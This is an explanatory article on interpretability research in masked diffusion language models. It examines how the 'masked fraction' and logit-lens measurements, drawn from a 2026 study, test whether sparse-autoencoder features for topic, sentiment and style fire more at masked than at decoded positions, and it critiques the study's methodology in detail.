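# Anticipatory and reactive encoding in language models

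## How the two kinds of model write, and where a future token can be represented

Anticipatory and reactive encoding are two patterns in the internal activity of language models. Encoding is anticipatory when the activity associated with some property of a text, such as its topic, is stronger in slots that are still blank, and reactive when it is stronger in slots that already hold a word. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) applied the terms in this sense to four diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them over many steps. Most language models instead write one word at a time, from left to right, and an older question about them is whether anything inside the model concerns words beyond the next one. The two lines of work measure different things, mostly because only a diffusion model has a place for a missing word.

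### Positions, vectors and attention

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a position in the sequence. The models discussed here are all transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a vector at every position. The vector has 768 numbers in the smallest diffusion models discussed below and 4,096 in the largest. It starts as a stored entry for the token at that position. Each layer then adds its output to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

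Inside a layer, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately, and attention carries information between positions. For each position, attention computes weights over the positions it can reach and adds a weighted average of their contents to that position's vector. After a few layers, the vector at position 5 may hold a good deal of information about the token at position 2. The model's designers choose which positions attention can reach, and this choice accounts for much of the difference between the two kinds of model. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 models of each kind on the same transformer design and list only two differences between the kinds: the attention rule and the token each model has to predict.

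### Writing from left to right

An autoregressive model breaks the probability of a text of $L$ tokens into a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\prod_{j=1}^{L}p_\theta(x_j\mid x_{<j})$$

Here $x_{<j}$ stands for all tokens before position $j$, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. Attention is causal, so a position can attend to itself and to earlier positions but not to later ones. Later tokens therefore can't change a vector the model has already computed, although later positions can still use it. The vector at position $j-1$ is used to predict token $j$, and training sums the error $-\log p_\theta(x_j\mid x_{<j})$ over an intact text, so every vector has the next token as its target.

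### Writing by filling in masks

A masked diffusion model learns from damaged text. For each training text the procedure draws a masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1 and replaces each token, independently and with probability $t$, with a special mask symbol. The model then has to recover the missing tokens. If $\tilde{x}$ is the damaged sequence and $M$ the set of masked positions, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in M}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid\tilde{x})\right]$$

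*Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) derives a loss of this form from a bound on the likelihood of the text, so a low loss guarantees that the model gives real text a high probability. The sum runs over masked positions only, because the network copies visible tokens to its output and the error there is zero. The factor $1/t$ gives each masking rate the same total weight on average. In a six-token text, an average of three tokens are masked at $t=1/2$, each with weight 2, and an average of one is masked at $t=1/6$, with weight 6.

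Attention in these models is bidirectional. Every position can attend to every other, to the left and to the right, visible or masked.

To write, the model starts from masks alone, or from a prompt followed by masks, and takes a number of denoising steps. Each step is one pass over the whole sequence, after which some masked slots may receive tokens. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, give the corresponding factorisation, which for $K$ steps reads

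$$p_\theta(x)=\sum_{x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(K)}}p(x^{(K)})\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_\theta(x^{(k-1)}\mid x^{(k)})$$

The sequence $x^{(K)}$ is all masks, $x^{(0)}$ is the finished text, and the sum covers every path from one to the other. The number of positions filled at each step depends on the schedule. When the masking rate falls from $t$ to $s$, each masked position receives a token with probability $(t-s)/t$, which is the linear case of the rule in *Where-to-Unmask* (2026). Visible tokens do not change. Within a step, the model draws the new tokens independently given the current sequence, a property that *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) states formally.

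### One sentence through both generators

In the example sentence "The striker scored a late goal", each word counts as one token. A left-to-right model needs something to start from, so position 0 holds a start marker.

| Step | Positions that exist, all visible | Vector that makes the prediction | Positions it can attend to | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 (start marker) | 0 | The |
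| 2 | 0–1 | 1 (The) | 0–1 | striker |
| 3 | 0–2 | 2 (striker) | 0–2 | scored |
| 4 | 0–3 | 3 (scored) | 0–3 | a |
| 5 | 0–4 | 4 (a) | 0–4 | late |
| 6 | 0–5 | 5 (late) | 0–5 | goal |

Now let a diffusion model write the same sentence without a prompt in three steps, with the masking rate falling from 1 to 2/3, then 1/3, then 0. The chance that a masked slot fills is 1/3 at the first step, 1/2 at the second and 1 at the third, which comes to two words a step on average. One possible run looks like this, with □ for a masked slot:

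| Step | Sequence at the start of the step | Visible | Masked | Each position can attend to | Tokens that the step adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ □ □ | none | 1–6 | 1–6 | The (1), goal (6) |
| 2 | The □ □ □ □ goal | 1, 6 | 2–5 | 1–6 | striker (2), scored (3) |
| 3 | The striker scored □ □ goal | 1–3, 6 | 4, 5 | 1–6 | a (4), late (5) |

At step 1, all six slots are masked and start from the same stored vector, the entry for the mask symbol, so any difference between them has to come from attention. With no words visible, attention averages six identical vectors. Sahoo and colleagues' network encodes word order with rotary embeddings, which change the attention weights according to distance but not the vectors being averaged. All six slots therefore end up with the same vector and the same prediction. At this point, "goal" at position 6 is a random draw from that shared prediction,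 and no vector holds any information about this particular sentence.

The draws in step 3 are independent, so they can produce words that don't fit together. If "a late" and "an early" fill the gap equally well, position 4 can come out as "an" and position 5 as "late". Before the draw there are only probabilities, so there is no settled future word for a vector to represent. When researchers report that a masked position already held the coming token, they mean that its vector favoured the token that was then drawn.

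In this run, the model filled the slots in random order. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also describes orders that start with the slots where the model's prediction is most certain. With such an order, the slots still empty late in a run are the hardest to predict, so they aren't a random sample of the text.

### Where the missing word can be

Suppose a left-to-right model has processed "The striker scored", so only positions 0 to 3 exist. If the computation already favours "goal" as the last word, that information has to be stored at one of these positions, in a vector that training also pushes towards another target, such as "a" at the position of "scored". A diffusion model given the same three words followed by three masks also has vectors at positions 4, 5 and 6, one per layer at each position. In the standard design, the output matrix converts the final-layer vector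 at position 6 into a prediction for that position.

Finding information about an unwritten token therefore means something different in the two kinds of model. Training pushes the vector at a masked slot to hold information about that slot's own token, so finding some there is expected. The open questions are how early it appears, in which layers, and for which properties of the text. Training likewise pushes an autoregressive model's vector at "scored" to hold information about the next token, "a". Information about "goal" at that point would need a further explanation. It might be there because it also helps with the current prediction, or the model might compute it only because later positions need it, which researchers call pre-caching.

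The vectors also differ in how long they last. The vectors an autoregressive model computes at "scored" stay available to positions 4, 5 and 6. A standard masked diffusion model passes only the tokens from one step to the next and recomputes every vector. The vectors at position 6 can influence other positions during the same pass, but they affect later steps only through the tokens the model draws in that pass.

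### Reading a vector

The residual stream does not come with labels, and single numbers in it rarely mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For a vector $v$, Zhou and colleagues use

$$h=\mathrm{TopK}\big((v-b_{\mathrm{dec}})W_{\mathrm{enc}}+b_{\mathrm{enc}},\,k\big),\qquad \hat{v}=hW_{\mathrm{dec}}+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

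In their smallest models, $v$ has 768 numbers. The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ turns them into 12,288 scores, one for each feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the 32 largest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction, a fixed list of 768 numbers, and adds the results to rebuild the vector. The two $b$ terms are learned constants. Training mainly reduces the squared difference between $v$ and $\hat{v}$. The score $h_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at one position, in one layer, at one denoising step.

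One feature in layer 7 of MDLM, the first of the four diffusion models, pushes the output towards "midfield", "winger" and "Championship", and is more active on sports news than on business news. The argument over anticipation is about this kind of activity at position 6, before "goal" appears. Zhou and colleagues omit the TopK cut from their measurements and keep every positive score, because the cut would set a feature ranked just outside the top 32 to zero.

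Masked and visible positions may hold rather different vectors, a complication that autoregressive models do not have, and the dictionary an SAE learns depends on the activations it was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained separate SAEs for masked and visible positions. Zhou and colleagues trained one SAE per layer on activations from the whole range of masking rates. This allows them to compare the same feature across both kinds of position, provided that one dictionary describes both about equally well.

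The logit lens applies the output matrix directly to a vector from a middle layer, skipping the layers in between and using no second network. If the top-scoring token matches the model's final output, the prediction has already formed by that layer. A poor match is harder to interpret, because middle layers may hold the information in a form that the output matrix does not fit. For MDLM, Zhou and colleagues therefore also ran the vectors through the part of the output stage that adjusts for the current noise level.

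A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to recover a known label from activations. Zhou and colleagues trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews with half the tokens masked. Accuracy rose from 80.9% at MDLM's lowest layer to 84.7% at layer 8. They averaged the vectors over all positions first, so these figures don't show which positions held the information. An accurate probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. In MDLM, interventions at layers 5 to 7 shifted the sentiment of the output by 74.2 percentage points, compared with 59.8 at layers 9 to 11, although the probes did better on the higher layers.

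### What the two terms mean

At each denoising step, Zhou and colleagues average the activations of features that mark an attribute (sports topic, positive sentiment, or formal or informal style). They take one average over masked positions and another over decoded positions, where the token is already in place. The encoding is anticipatory if the masked average is higher and reactive if the decoded average is higher. The masked fraction expresses this comparison on a scale from 0 to 1, with the dividing line at 0.5.

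This is a weaker notion than the usual meaning of "anticipatory". It concerns averages, and attributes rather than words, so a sports feature can be active at position 6 without anything there representing "goal". A masked position contains only what attention brings in and what the model infers from it. Once "striker" is visible, a sports feature at a masked position is a reasonable guess from context. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such activity shows the model planning ahead, which may be right, but the average alone does not establish it. The comparison does not apply to autoregressive models, because they have no masked positions.

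### The four diffusion models, and Dream's shift

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Numbers per vector | Starting point | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 124 million | 12 | 768 | from scratch | masked-token loss |
| SEDD | 124 million | 12 | 768 | from scratch | score entropy |
| LLaDA | 8 billion | 32 | 4,096 | from scratch | masked-token loss |
| Dream | 7 billion | 28 | 3,584 | Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model | masked-token loss |

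MDLM is Sahoo and colleagues' model. SEDD has the same architecture and training data (OpenWebText, a collection of web pages) but a different loss. Its loss, score entropy, trains the network to estimate how much more probable one sequence is than another that differs from it in a single token. Zhou and colleagues use the pair as a natural experiment on the effect of the loss. They loosely describe both as GPT-2 architectures, after OpenAI's early autoregressive model, but the network in Sahoo and colleagues' paper has bidirectional attention and takes the current noise level as an extra input.

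LLaDA and Dream are the large models of the group, and *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) describes both as extensions of MDLM's architecture to billions of parameters. LLaDA was trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, while Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and was then trained as a diffusion model on 580 billion tokens. Dream's loss also weights each masked token according to how close the visible tokens are. Because the models differ in training data and loss as well, a contrast between them cannot be attributed to their starting points alone.

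Dream also keeps the autoregressive arrangement of Qwen2.5, in which the vector at position $i$ predicts the token at position $i+1$. Ye and colleagues state that they preserve it throughout diffusion training so as not to disturb what the inherited weights already encode. A conventional diffusion model instead predicts each missing token at that token's own position. *Dream-Coder 7B* (2025), which describes a related model for program code, draws the same contrast.

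Because of the shift, Dream does not predict a missing token from the vector at that token's own position. In "The striker scored □ □ goal", positions 4 and 5 are masked. LLaDA predicts each missing token from the vector at its own position. Dream predicts the token at position 4 from position 3, where "scored" is already visible, and the token at position 5 from position 4. Position 5 is masked, but its vector has no missing token to predict, since "goal" already occupies position 6. Zhou and colleagues note the shift in their logit-lens set-up, but they classify activity as masked or decoded by the status of its own position and state no correction for the shift. Some of Dream's activity about a coming token may therefore be counted as activity at a decoded position.

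## Measuring whether features fire on masked or decoded positions

Zhou and colleagues measure the masked fraction in two steps. First, they use human-written texts to search each model's SAEs for features that mark an attribute. Then they have the model generate its own texts and record how active those features are at masked and decoded positions. Some choices in the first step limit how the measurements from the second can be interpreted.

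### Finding features that mark an attribute

An attribute here is a contrast between two sets of texts. Topic contrasts 5,000 sports articles with 5,000 business articles from AG News, a collection of news stories in four categories, and sentiment contrasts 5,000 positive with 5,000 negative film reviews from IMDB. The researchers found that contrasting sports with business alone, rather than with all the other news categories, gave features that interfered less with other attributes. However, a "sports" feature then only has to separate sports from business, so a feature that happens to be weak on financial prose would also qualify.

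Zhou and colleagues used two corpora for style. For MDLM and SEDD, they used 9,274 sentences from news articles and reader comments, which Ellie Pavlick and Joel Tetreault had published with crowdworkers' formality scores from −3 to +3. Zhou and colleagues took 2,500 sentences scoring at least 1 as formal and 2,500 scoring at most −1 as informal. The resulting features worked poorly in the larger models. When the researchers used them to push LLaDA towards formality, it produced loops about the "president of the Senate". For LLaDA and Dream, they therefore ran a formality classifier over 20,000 IMDB reviews. It rated 6,587 as clearly formal and only 263 as clearly informal, so they compared 263 reviews of each kind. They tracked formality in the small models and informality in the large ones, whose output is already mostly formal.

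Each text then goes through the model three times, with a random 30%, 50% or 70% of its tokens masked. The SAE encodes the vector at every position, masked or visible, and a running tally keeps the mean and variance of each feature in each class. From these comes an effect size for feature $j$, known as Cohen's $d$:

$$d_j=\frac{\bar h_j^{A}-\bar h_j^{B}}{\sqrt{\big(\mathrm{Var}(h_j^{A})+\mathrm{Var}(h_j^{B})\big)/2}}$$

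The numerator is the difference between the mean activations in class A (say, sports) and class B (business). The denominator is the typical spread within a class. If a feature averages 0.40 on sports and 0.25 on business, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in both, then $d=0.15/0.25=0.6$. The means are invented, but 0.60 is the actual $d$ for the strongest sports feature in layer 7 of MDLM, which promotes "midfield" and "winger".

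The averages are taken over all positions, masked and visible, so the selection does not directly favour either kind of encoding. A feature can have a high $d$ because it activates on sports words or because it activates on masked positions near them.

Next, the researchers rank the features by the size of $d$ and apply the Mann–Whitney U test to the top 300. This test checks whether values from one class tend to be higher than those from the other. A feature passes if $p<0.01$ after a Bonferroni correction for 300 tests, so its uncorrected $p$ must be below about 0.00003. The researchers save the 50 strongest features in each direction and track the top 20.

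The test is a weaker filter than it looks. It corrects for 300 comparisons, although the ranking had already covered all 12,288 features in the small models' dictionaries. With 5,000 texts per class, a $d$ of only 0.1 would be enough to pass, even if the test counted each text just once. In practice the ranking selects the features, and it would produce a top 20 even if every effect were small.

This matters most for sentiment. At the deepest layer with an SAE, the strongest topic feature has a $d$ of 0.60 in MDLM, 0.84 in SEDD, 1.13 in LLaDA and 1.67 in Dream. The strongest positive-sentiment features reach only 0.17, 0.27, 0.43 and 0.51, respectively. In their analysis of interference between attributes, Zhou and colleagues give 0.2 as the minimum size of $d$ for selected features, but MDLM's best three positive-sentiment features at layer 7 have values of only 0.15 to 0.17.

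The labels also overlap. In MDLM's layer 7, the feature that promotes "Securities", "industrial" and "regulatory" is the strongest marker of business in the topic contrast and the second-strongest marker of formality. The "midfield" feature is among the 50 strongest for positive sentiment, with a $d$ of 0.09. Across models and layers, the top-20 sets for two attributes share zero to five features, with an average of 1.1. "Formality features" therefore means features that separate one formal corpus from one informal corpus.

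### From twenty features to one number

In the second half of the procedure, each model generates 5,000 texts. MDLM and SEDD generate without a prompt over 1,024 denoising steps. LLaDA and Dream continue neutral openings such as "I think this is", with 64 steps for LLaDA and 256 for Dream. At every step, the SAE encodes the vectors at all positions, and the researchers record the activations of the 20 features.

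Most of these texts are not about sports. To study how an attribute emerges, the researchers run a classifier over the finished texts and keep those it assigns to the target class with a confidence of at least 0.8, or 0.6 for informality. For topic, between 7% and 18% of the texts pass this filter, roughly 350 to 900 per model. The masked-fraction analysis presumably uses the same subset, though the researchers do not say so.

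At each step $t$, the positions fall into two pools. Let $\bar h^{\mathrm{mask}}(t)$ be the mean activation of the 20 features over the masked positions and $\bar h^{\mathrm{unmask}}(t)$ the mean over the decoded ones. The masked fraction is

$$F(t)=\frac{\bar h^{\mathrm{mask}}(t)}{\bar h^{\mathrm{mask}}(t)+\bar h^{\mathrm{unmask}}(t)}$$

If a text has six masked positions with a mean activation of 0.30 and four decoded positions with a mean of 0.10, then $F=0.30/(0.30+0.10)=0.75$. This is above 0.5, so the encoding counts as anticipatory. A fraction of 0.75 means the features are, on average, three times as active at masked positions as at decoded ones. At 0.80 they are four times as active, at 0.55 about 1.2 times, and at 0.10 they are nine times as active at decoded positions.

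The name "masked fraction" suggests the share of all feature activity that sits at masked positions, which is a different quantity. A token stays fixed once the model has placed it (a defining property of masked diffusion, according to *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026)), so the masked pool only shrinks. If both means stay constant while it does, the two quantities separate:

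| Masked positions left | Total activation, masked | Total activation, decoded | Masked share of the total | Masked fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The share of a feature's total activation that falls on masked positions depends mostly on how much of the text the model has decoded. The masked fraction compares the feature's average activation on masked positions with its average on decoded ones, so it is a better measure of which kind of position the feature fires on.

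The formula also averages over 20 features without normalizing their activations, which may differ a good deal in scale. If 19 features average 0.1 at masked positions and 0.2 at decoded ones, while one strong feature averages 4.0 and 1.0, the pooled means are 0.295 and 0.24, and the fraction is 0.55. The set would count as anticipatory although 19 of its 20 features are reactive.

### Results in the four models

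Zhou and colleagues report the results as curves over the denoising process and describe them in words, with approximate values for MDLM.

| Model | Layers measured | Topic | Sentiment | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 5, 6, 7 of 12 | anticipatory at all three, about 0.55–0.80 early on, strongest at layer 7 | starts at about 0.10 at layer 5, less reactive with depth, about 0.65 early on at layer 7 | reactive at layer 5, mixed at 6 and 7 |
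| SEDD | 5, 6, 7 of 12 | above 0.5 | below 0.5 at the shallower layers | broadly as in MDLM |
| LLaDA | 8, 14, 20, 26 of 32 | anticipatory at 8 and 14, reactive deeper | mildly reactive at most layers, anticipatory at 26 | mildly reactive at most layers |
| Dream | 8, 13, 17, 23 of 28 | near 0.5 for about 75% of the process, then slightly reactive at 8 and 23 | near 0.5, little change later | near 0.5, little change later |

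The contrast between topic and sentiment features is sharpest at MDLM's layer 5. Topic features there are somewhat more active at blanks than at words, while sentiment features start out about nine times as active at words as at blanks. Two layers later, sentiment features are also more active at blanks. Blanks receive information about the rest of the text only through attention, so lower layers may detect sentiment in the visible words and the following layers may pass it to the blanks. If so, topic information has already spread to the blanks by layer 5.

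One problem with this reading is that each layer has its own SAE and its own 20 features, so the comparison does not follow one set of features through the network. Another is that LLaDA's topic features change in the opposite direction, from anticipatory at layers 8 and 14 to reactive at layers 20 and 26. The two models may not conflict, since the MDLM measurements stop just past the middle of the network while the LLaDA measurements continue to about four-fifths of the depth. But these results do not establish a general rule about depth.

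SEDD's curves resemble MDLM's but are noisier and stay closer to 0.5. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to SEDD's loss, which produces smaller SAE activations. Means of 0.003 and 0.001 give the same ratio, 0.75, as means of 0.30 and 0.10, but small fluctuations change the ratio much more when both means are tiny.

The same researchers summarise the analysis more strongly in a separate appendix on the theory of steering. They write that attribute features fire preferentially on masked positions across all four models through the early and middle parts of the process, with values of 0.55 to 0.80 "for anticipatory attributes". The detailed results do not show this preference across all four models. Dream stays near 0.5 for most of the process, LLaDA's sentiment and informality features are mildly reactive at most layers, and sentiment in MDLM begins at 0.10 at layer 5. They report the range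 of 0.55 to 0.80 for topic in MDLM, and limiting it to anticipatory attributes excludes every value below 0.5 by definition.

In the data, topic features fire more on masked positions than on decoded ones in MDLM, in SEDD and at two of LLaDA's four layers. Sentiment features clearly do so only at MDLM's layer 7 and LLaDA's layer 26.

### The mask symbol and the missing controls

A feature can be more active at masked positions for reasons unrelated to the upcoming text. All masked positions share the mask token's embedding. If a feature's direction overlaps with what the layers compute from that embedding, the feature will be active at masked positions in any text.

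Cohen's $d$ would not screen such features out. The sports and business articles have the same masking rates, so activity that depends on the mask symbol alone cancels in the numerator. It does not cancel in the masked fraction. Here is an invented feature that passes the selection and gives the same 0.75 as before:

| | Mean at masked positions | Mean at decoded positions | Masked fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
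| Sports text | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Business text | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Difference due to topic | 0.05 | 0.05 | |

The topic-dependent part of this feature's activity is 0.05 at both masked and decoded positions, so the feature is not anticipatory. Measured by the masked fraction, however, it appears anticipatory, and more so in business text than in sports text.

Training gives some reason to expect features to fire more at masked positions than at visible words by default. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026), a paper on an additional training objective for these models, describes LLaDA's original loss, which counts only the predictions at masked positions. A feature that raises the score of "midfield" can therefore lower the loss directly only at a masked position. At a visible word, it can lower the loss only by affecting predictions at masked positions.

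In MDLM's layer 5, sentiment features are far less active at masked positions than at decoded ones, so the mask symbol can't simply raise the activity of all features. The published comparison does not rule out such an effect on particular features, including some of the 20 topic features.

Zhou and colleagues do not report a baseline masked fraction for features unrelated to the attribute, such as 20 random features with similar average activation. They could also have tracked the 50 strongest business features, which their procedure already saves, in the texts that turned out to be about sports. Or they could have tracked the sports features in the texts that the topic filter discards, which make up 80% or more of the total. If the masked fraction for sports features is just as high in runs that end in a story about interest rates, then a fraction of 0.75 has nothing to do with the coming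 topic.

The published training results don't include separate reconstruction errors for masked and decoded positions, so it is unclear whether the shared SAE describes both equally well. The separate SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained can reveal features that exist only at masked positions, but they can't be used to calculate a masked fraction, because feature 500 in one SAE has no particular connection with feature 500 in the other.

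### A constant background pulls the ratio towards 0.5

The masked fraction is a ratio, so it changes when a background adds the same amount to both means. In the worked example, a background of 0.40 raises the means from 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.70 and 0.50. The difference is still 0.20, but the fraction drops from 0.75 to 0.58. With a background of 2.0, it would be 0.52.

Such a background is quite likely here because the measurements leave out the TopK cut. During training, the size of a score outside the top 32 doesn't affect the reconstruction, so without the cut, small positive scores with little meaning can enter both means.

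A value of 0.5 is therefore ambiguous, because masked and decoded positions may carry the attribute equally strongly, or neither may carry it and only the background remains. Dream's long stretch near 0.5 probably means that neither carries it. Zhou and colleagues link the stretch to their finding that no attribute features emerge in Dream before the final quarter of the process. If so, there was little or nothing to encode yet, and the stretch is not evidence of balanced encoding.

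Reporting the two means alongside the ratio would resolve most of this. Reporting their difference divided by the spread, as in Cohen's $d$, would also help to the same extent, because subtracting one mean from the other cancels any constant background.

### Empty pools, prompts and the order of filling

MDLM and SEDD start with every position masked, so $\bar h^{\mathrm{unmask}}$ and the fraction are undefined at the first step. Similarly, the mean over masked positions is undefined at the last step once no masks remain. Zhou and colleagues do not describe how they handled these cases. If their code sets the mean of an empty pool to zero, the fraction at the first step is exactly 1, and the smoothing spreads that value to neighbouring steps. This has a limited effect in the small models, where the smoothing window covers 31 of 1,024 steps. In LLaDA, the window covers 5 of 64 steps, so one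 artificial value could distort the start of a curve.

LLaDA and Dream start with the prompt already visible. Whether the prompt counts as decoded text is another unstated choice, and it could determine whether a value is classed as anticipatory or reactive. Suppose a four-token prompt has a mean activation of 0.05 on sports features because its words are deliberately neutral. The model has written four tokens with a mean of 0.30, and the masked positions have a mean of 0.20. Without the prompt, the fraction is $0.20/0.50=0.40$, which is reactive. Including the prompt lowers the decoded mean to 0.175 and raises the fraction to 0.53, which is anticipatory. The ten prompts have three to six words each and the texts are only 64 tokens long, so the prompt would make up a large part of the decoded pool early in a run.

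The order in which a model fills its blanks may also affect the topic fraction. MDLM fills them at random, so the masked and decoded pools differ in timing but not systematically in the kind of word they hold. In LLaDA and Dream, the order depends on the model's own predictions: LLaDA leaves its least confident ones masked, and Dream uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. These models probably often fill in easy tokens first, such as "the" or a full stop, and leave names and technical terms for later. Sports features would then be weak at decoded positions early on only because of which words had been filled in. This would raise the topic fraction in LLaDA and Dream even if the features carried no information about the coming text.

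Dream predicts each token from the position before it, so when a random half of the positions are masked, about half of the masked tokens are predicted from decoded positions. Sorting each position by whether the position to its right is masked or decoded would correct for this. The correction might move Dream's late topic values at layers 8 and 23 back across the line between masked and decoded, since the reported shift in those values is slight.

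One of the LLaDA results is also based on unstable data. The researchers drew random subsets of the filtered texts and checked how many they needed before the timing profile of the features stabilized. For MDLM, SEDD and Dream, 200 texts or fewer were always enough. LLaDA typically needed 200, and at most 500 when the profile stabilized. The profile for topic at LLaDA's layer 14, based on 346 texts, never met the stability criterion, and layer 14 is one of the two layers where topic counts as anticipatory. The check measured when the features were active, not how their activity was split between blanks and words, so it does not overturn the result. The instability does suggest that the topic features at that layer are weak, which is also the researchers' explanation.

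### Why the curves return to 0.5

All the anticipatory curves drift back towards 0.5 as more of a text is decoded. Zhou and colleagues say this is expected because the two pools become less distinct as most positions are unmasked.

If they mean the size of the pools, the explanation fails. In the worked example, the masked pool shrank from nine positions to one and the fraction stayed at 0.75, because an average does not depend on how many positions go into it. A small pool makes the average noisier, but that noise does not by itself push the ratio towards the middle.

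The exception is if the researchers computed a fraction for each text and then averaged the fractions. Suppose each text has one blank left, the feature's activation there is 0 in half the texts and 0.60 in the other half, and the decoded mean is 0.10. The pooled mean at the blanks is still 0.30, so pooling first gives a fraction of 0.75. Computing each text's fraction first gives 0 and 0.86, which average 0.43. The shrinking pool of blanks would then lower the curve without any change in the model. Their formula suggests that they pooled first, but they don't state the order explicitly.

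Otherwise the activations themselves must have changed. The decoded mean may rise because the visible text fills with words like "striker" and "goal" that activate sports features directly. Or the masked mean may fall because information about the topic becomes less useful as the text fills in. When nearly everything is blank, a general guess about the topic is the most useful information a model can have at a masked position. But in "The striker scored □ late goal", the surrounding words determine that the blank is "a", so a sports feature there no longer improves the prediction much.

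Read charitably, the original explanation is that masked and decoded positions end up with nearly the same context, so their activation vectors become more alike. That may well be true, but it does not follow from the falling number of masks. Separate means for masked and decoded positions would again help to decide between the explanations, which predict different changes: a rising decoded mean, a falling masked mean, or both converging on a common value.

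### Features that weaken under noise

Another analysis in the same study seems at first to contradict the finding about topic. The researchers measured how well the selected features separate the two classes in MDLM at different noise levels, dividing the noise scale $\sigma$ into five bins with equal numbers of observations. In MDLM, noise level $\sigma$ masks a fraction $1-e^{-\sigma}$ of the tokens, so the bin boundaries at 0.221, 0.514, 0.915 and 1.61 correspond to about 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% masked.

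They recomputed Cohen's $d$ in each bin for the top 20 features of each layer, then calculated the coefficient of variation of its absolute value (the standard deviation divided by the mean) across the five bins. The median ranged from 13.9% to 21.7%, depending on the attribute and the layer. They cite this analysis elsewhere in the paper for the claim that activations vary by less than 15% across noise levels, but by their own figures only 20% to 60% of the features stay under 15%. The analysis also measured how well the features discriminate between classes, not how strongly they activate.

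The direction of the change differs by attribute. About half of the 50 strongest sentiment features discriminate better as noise increases (54% at layer 5, 48% at layer 6 and 44% at layer 7). One sentiment feature's $d$ rises from 0.007 in nearly clean text to 0.170 in nearly blank text. Most topic features get worse at telling sports from business as the text disappears, and only 28% improve at layer 5 and 26% at layers 6 and 7. Zhou and colleagues name topic as an example of the coarse information that a model infers from heavily masked input, but their own percentages fit this poorly.

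So topic features favour blanks early in generation, when almost everything is masked, and yet most of them discriminate less well under heavy masking. Both can hold, because the two analyses compare different things. The noise analysis compares sports texts with business texts, averaging over blanks and words together. The masked fraction compares blanks with words inside texts that end up being about sports. An invented feature with a standard deviation of 0.4 in every case shows how they can move apart:

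| Ten positions | Sports, masked | Sports, decoded | Business, masked | Business, decoded | Cohen's $d$ | Masked fraction in sports text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 masked | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 8 masked | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.75 |

With eight positions masked, the model has less context and distinguishes sports from business texts less clearly, and $d$ falls by more than half. Within the sports text, activity shrinks faster at unmasked words than at masked positions, so the masked fraction rises.

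The analyses also use different texts. The noise analysis uses human-written articles with random masks, while the masked fraction comes from the model's own output, filtered by how it ended. The researchers chose the features at masking rates of 30% to 70%, but well over 90% of positions are masked in the first few per cent of a run, where MDLM's topic curve is high.

Still, the noise analysis makes it harder to interpret the early topic values as planning. A feature can be much more active at masked positions than at decoded ones while barely distinguishing text that will be about sports from text that will be about business. The last row of the table is a mild example. Computing Cohen's $d$ at masked positions alone, in each noise bin, would connect the two analyses. If sports features at masked positions still separated sports from business with more than 80% of the text masked, that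 would show that those positions hold topic information. A high masked fraction with a $d$ near zero would suggest that the features respond to the mask symbol instead.

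## Reading the coming token at a masked position

A high masked fraction means that features for a broad attribute, such as sports, are more active at masked positions than at words. It does not show whether a masked position already encodes the specific word that the model will write there. To check this, researchers can turn the vector at a masked position into a token prediction and compare it with the token the model later places there.

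### A grid of layers and denoising steps

Zhou and colleagues made this comparison with the logit lens. They generated texts with all four diffusion models and, at every denoising step, applied the output matrix $W$ to the vectors from a range of layers. If $v_i^{\ell,t}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ at step $t$, the lens prediction is the token with the highest score:

$$\hat{y}_i^{\ell,t}=\arg\max_{y}\,\big(W v_i^{\ell,t}\big)_y$$

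Agreement is the percentage of positions where this prediction matches the final token. Each combination of layer and step has its own value, so the results form a grid. Here is part of the grid for MDLM, from 200 texts that the model generated in 128 steps:

| Denoising step | Block 0 (first layer) | Block 5 | Block 8 | Block 11 (last layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
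| 64 | 11.3% | 37.9% | 53.3% | 60.1% |
| 127 | 20.9% | 54.9% | 77.4% | 86.9% |

At masked positions, agreement at block 11 rises from 3.6% at the first step to 53.1% at the last. Agreement across all positions also rises over the run in every layer, and after the first step it rises with depth. However, these pooled values include visible positions, where a match only means that the lens recovered a word the model had received as input, and by step 127 nearly every position is visible.

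The starting value reflects almost no information. At step 0, every position in MDLM has the same vector, so the lens gives the same token everywhere. A single common token, such as a comma or "the", would probably match a few per cent of the tokens in any English text.

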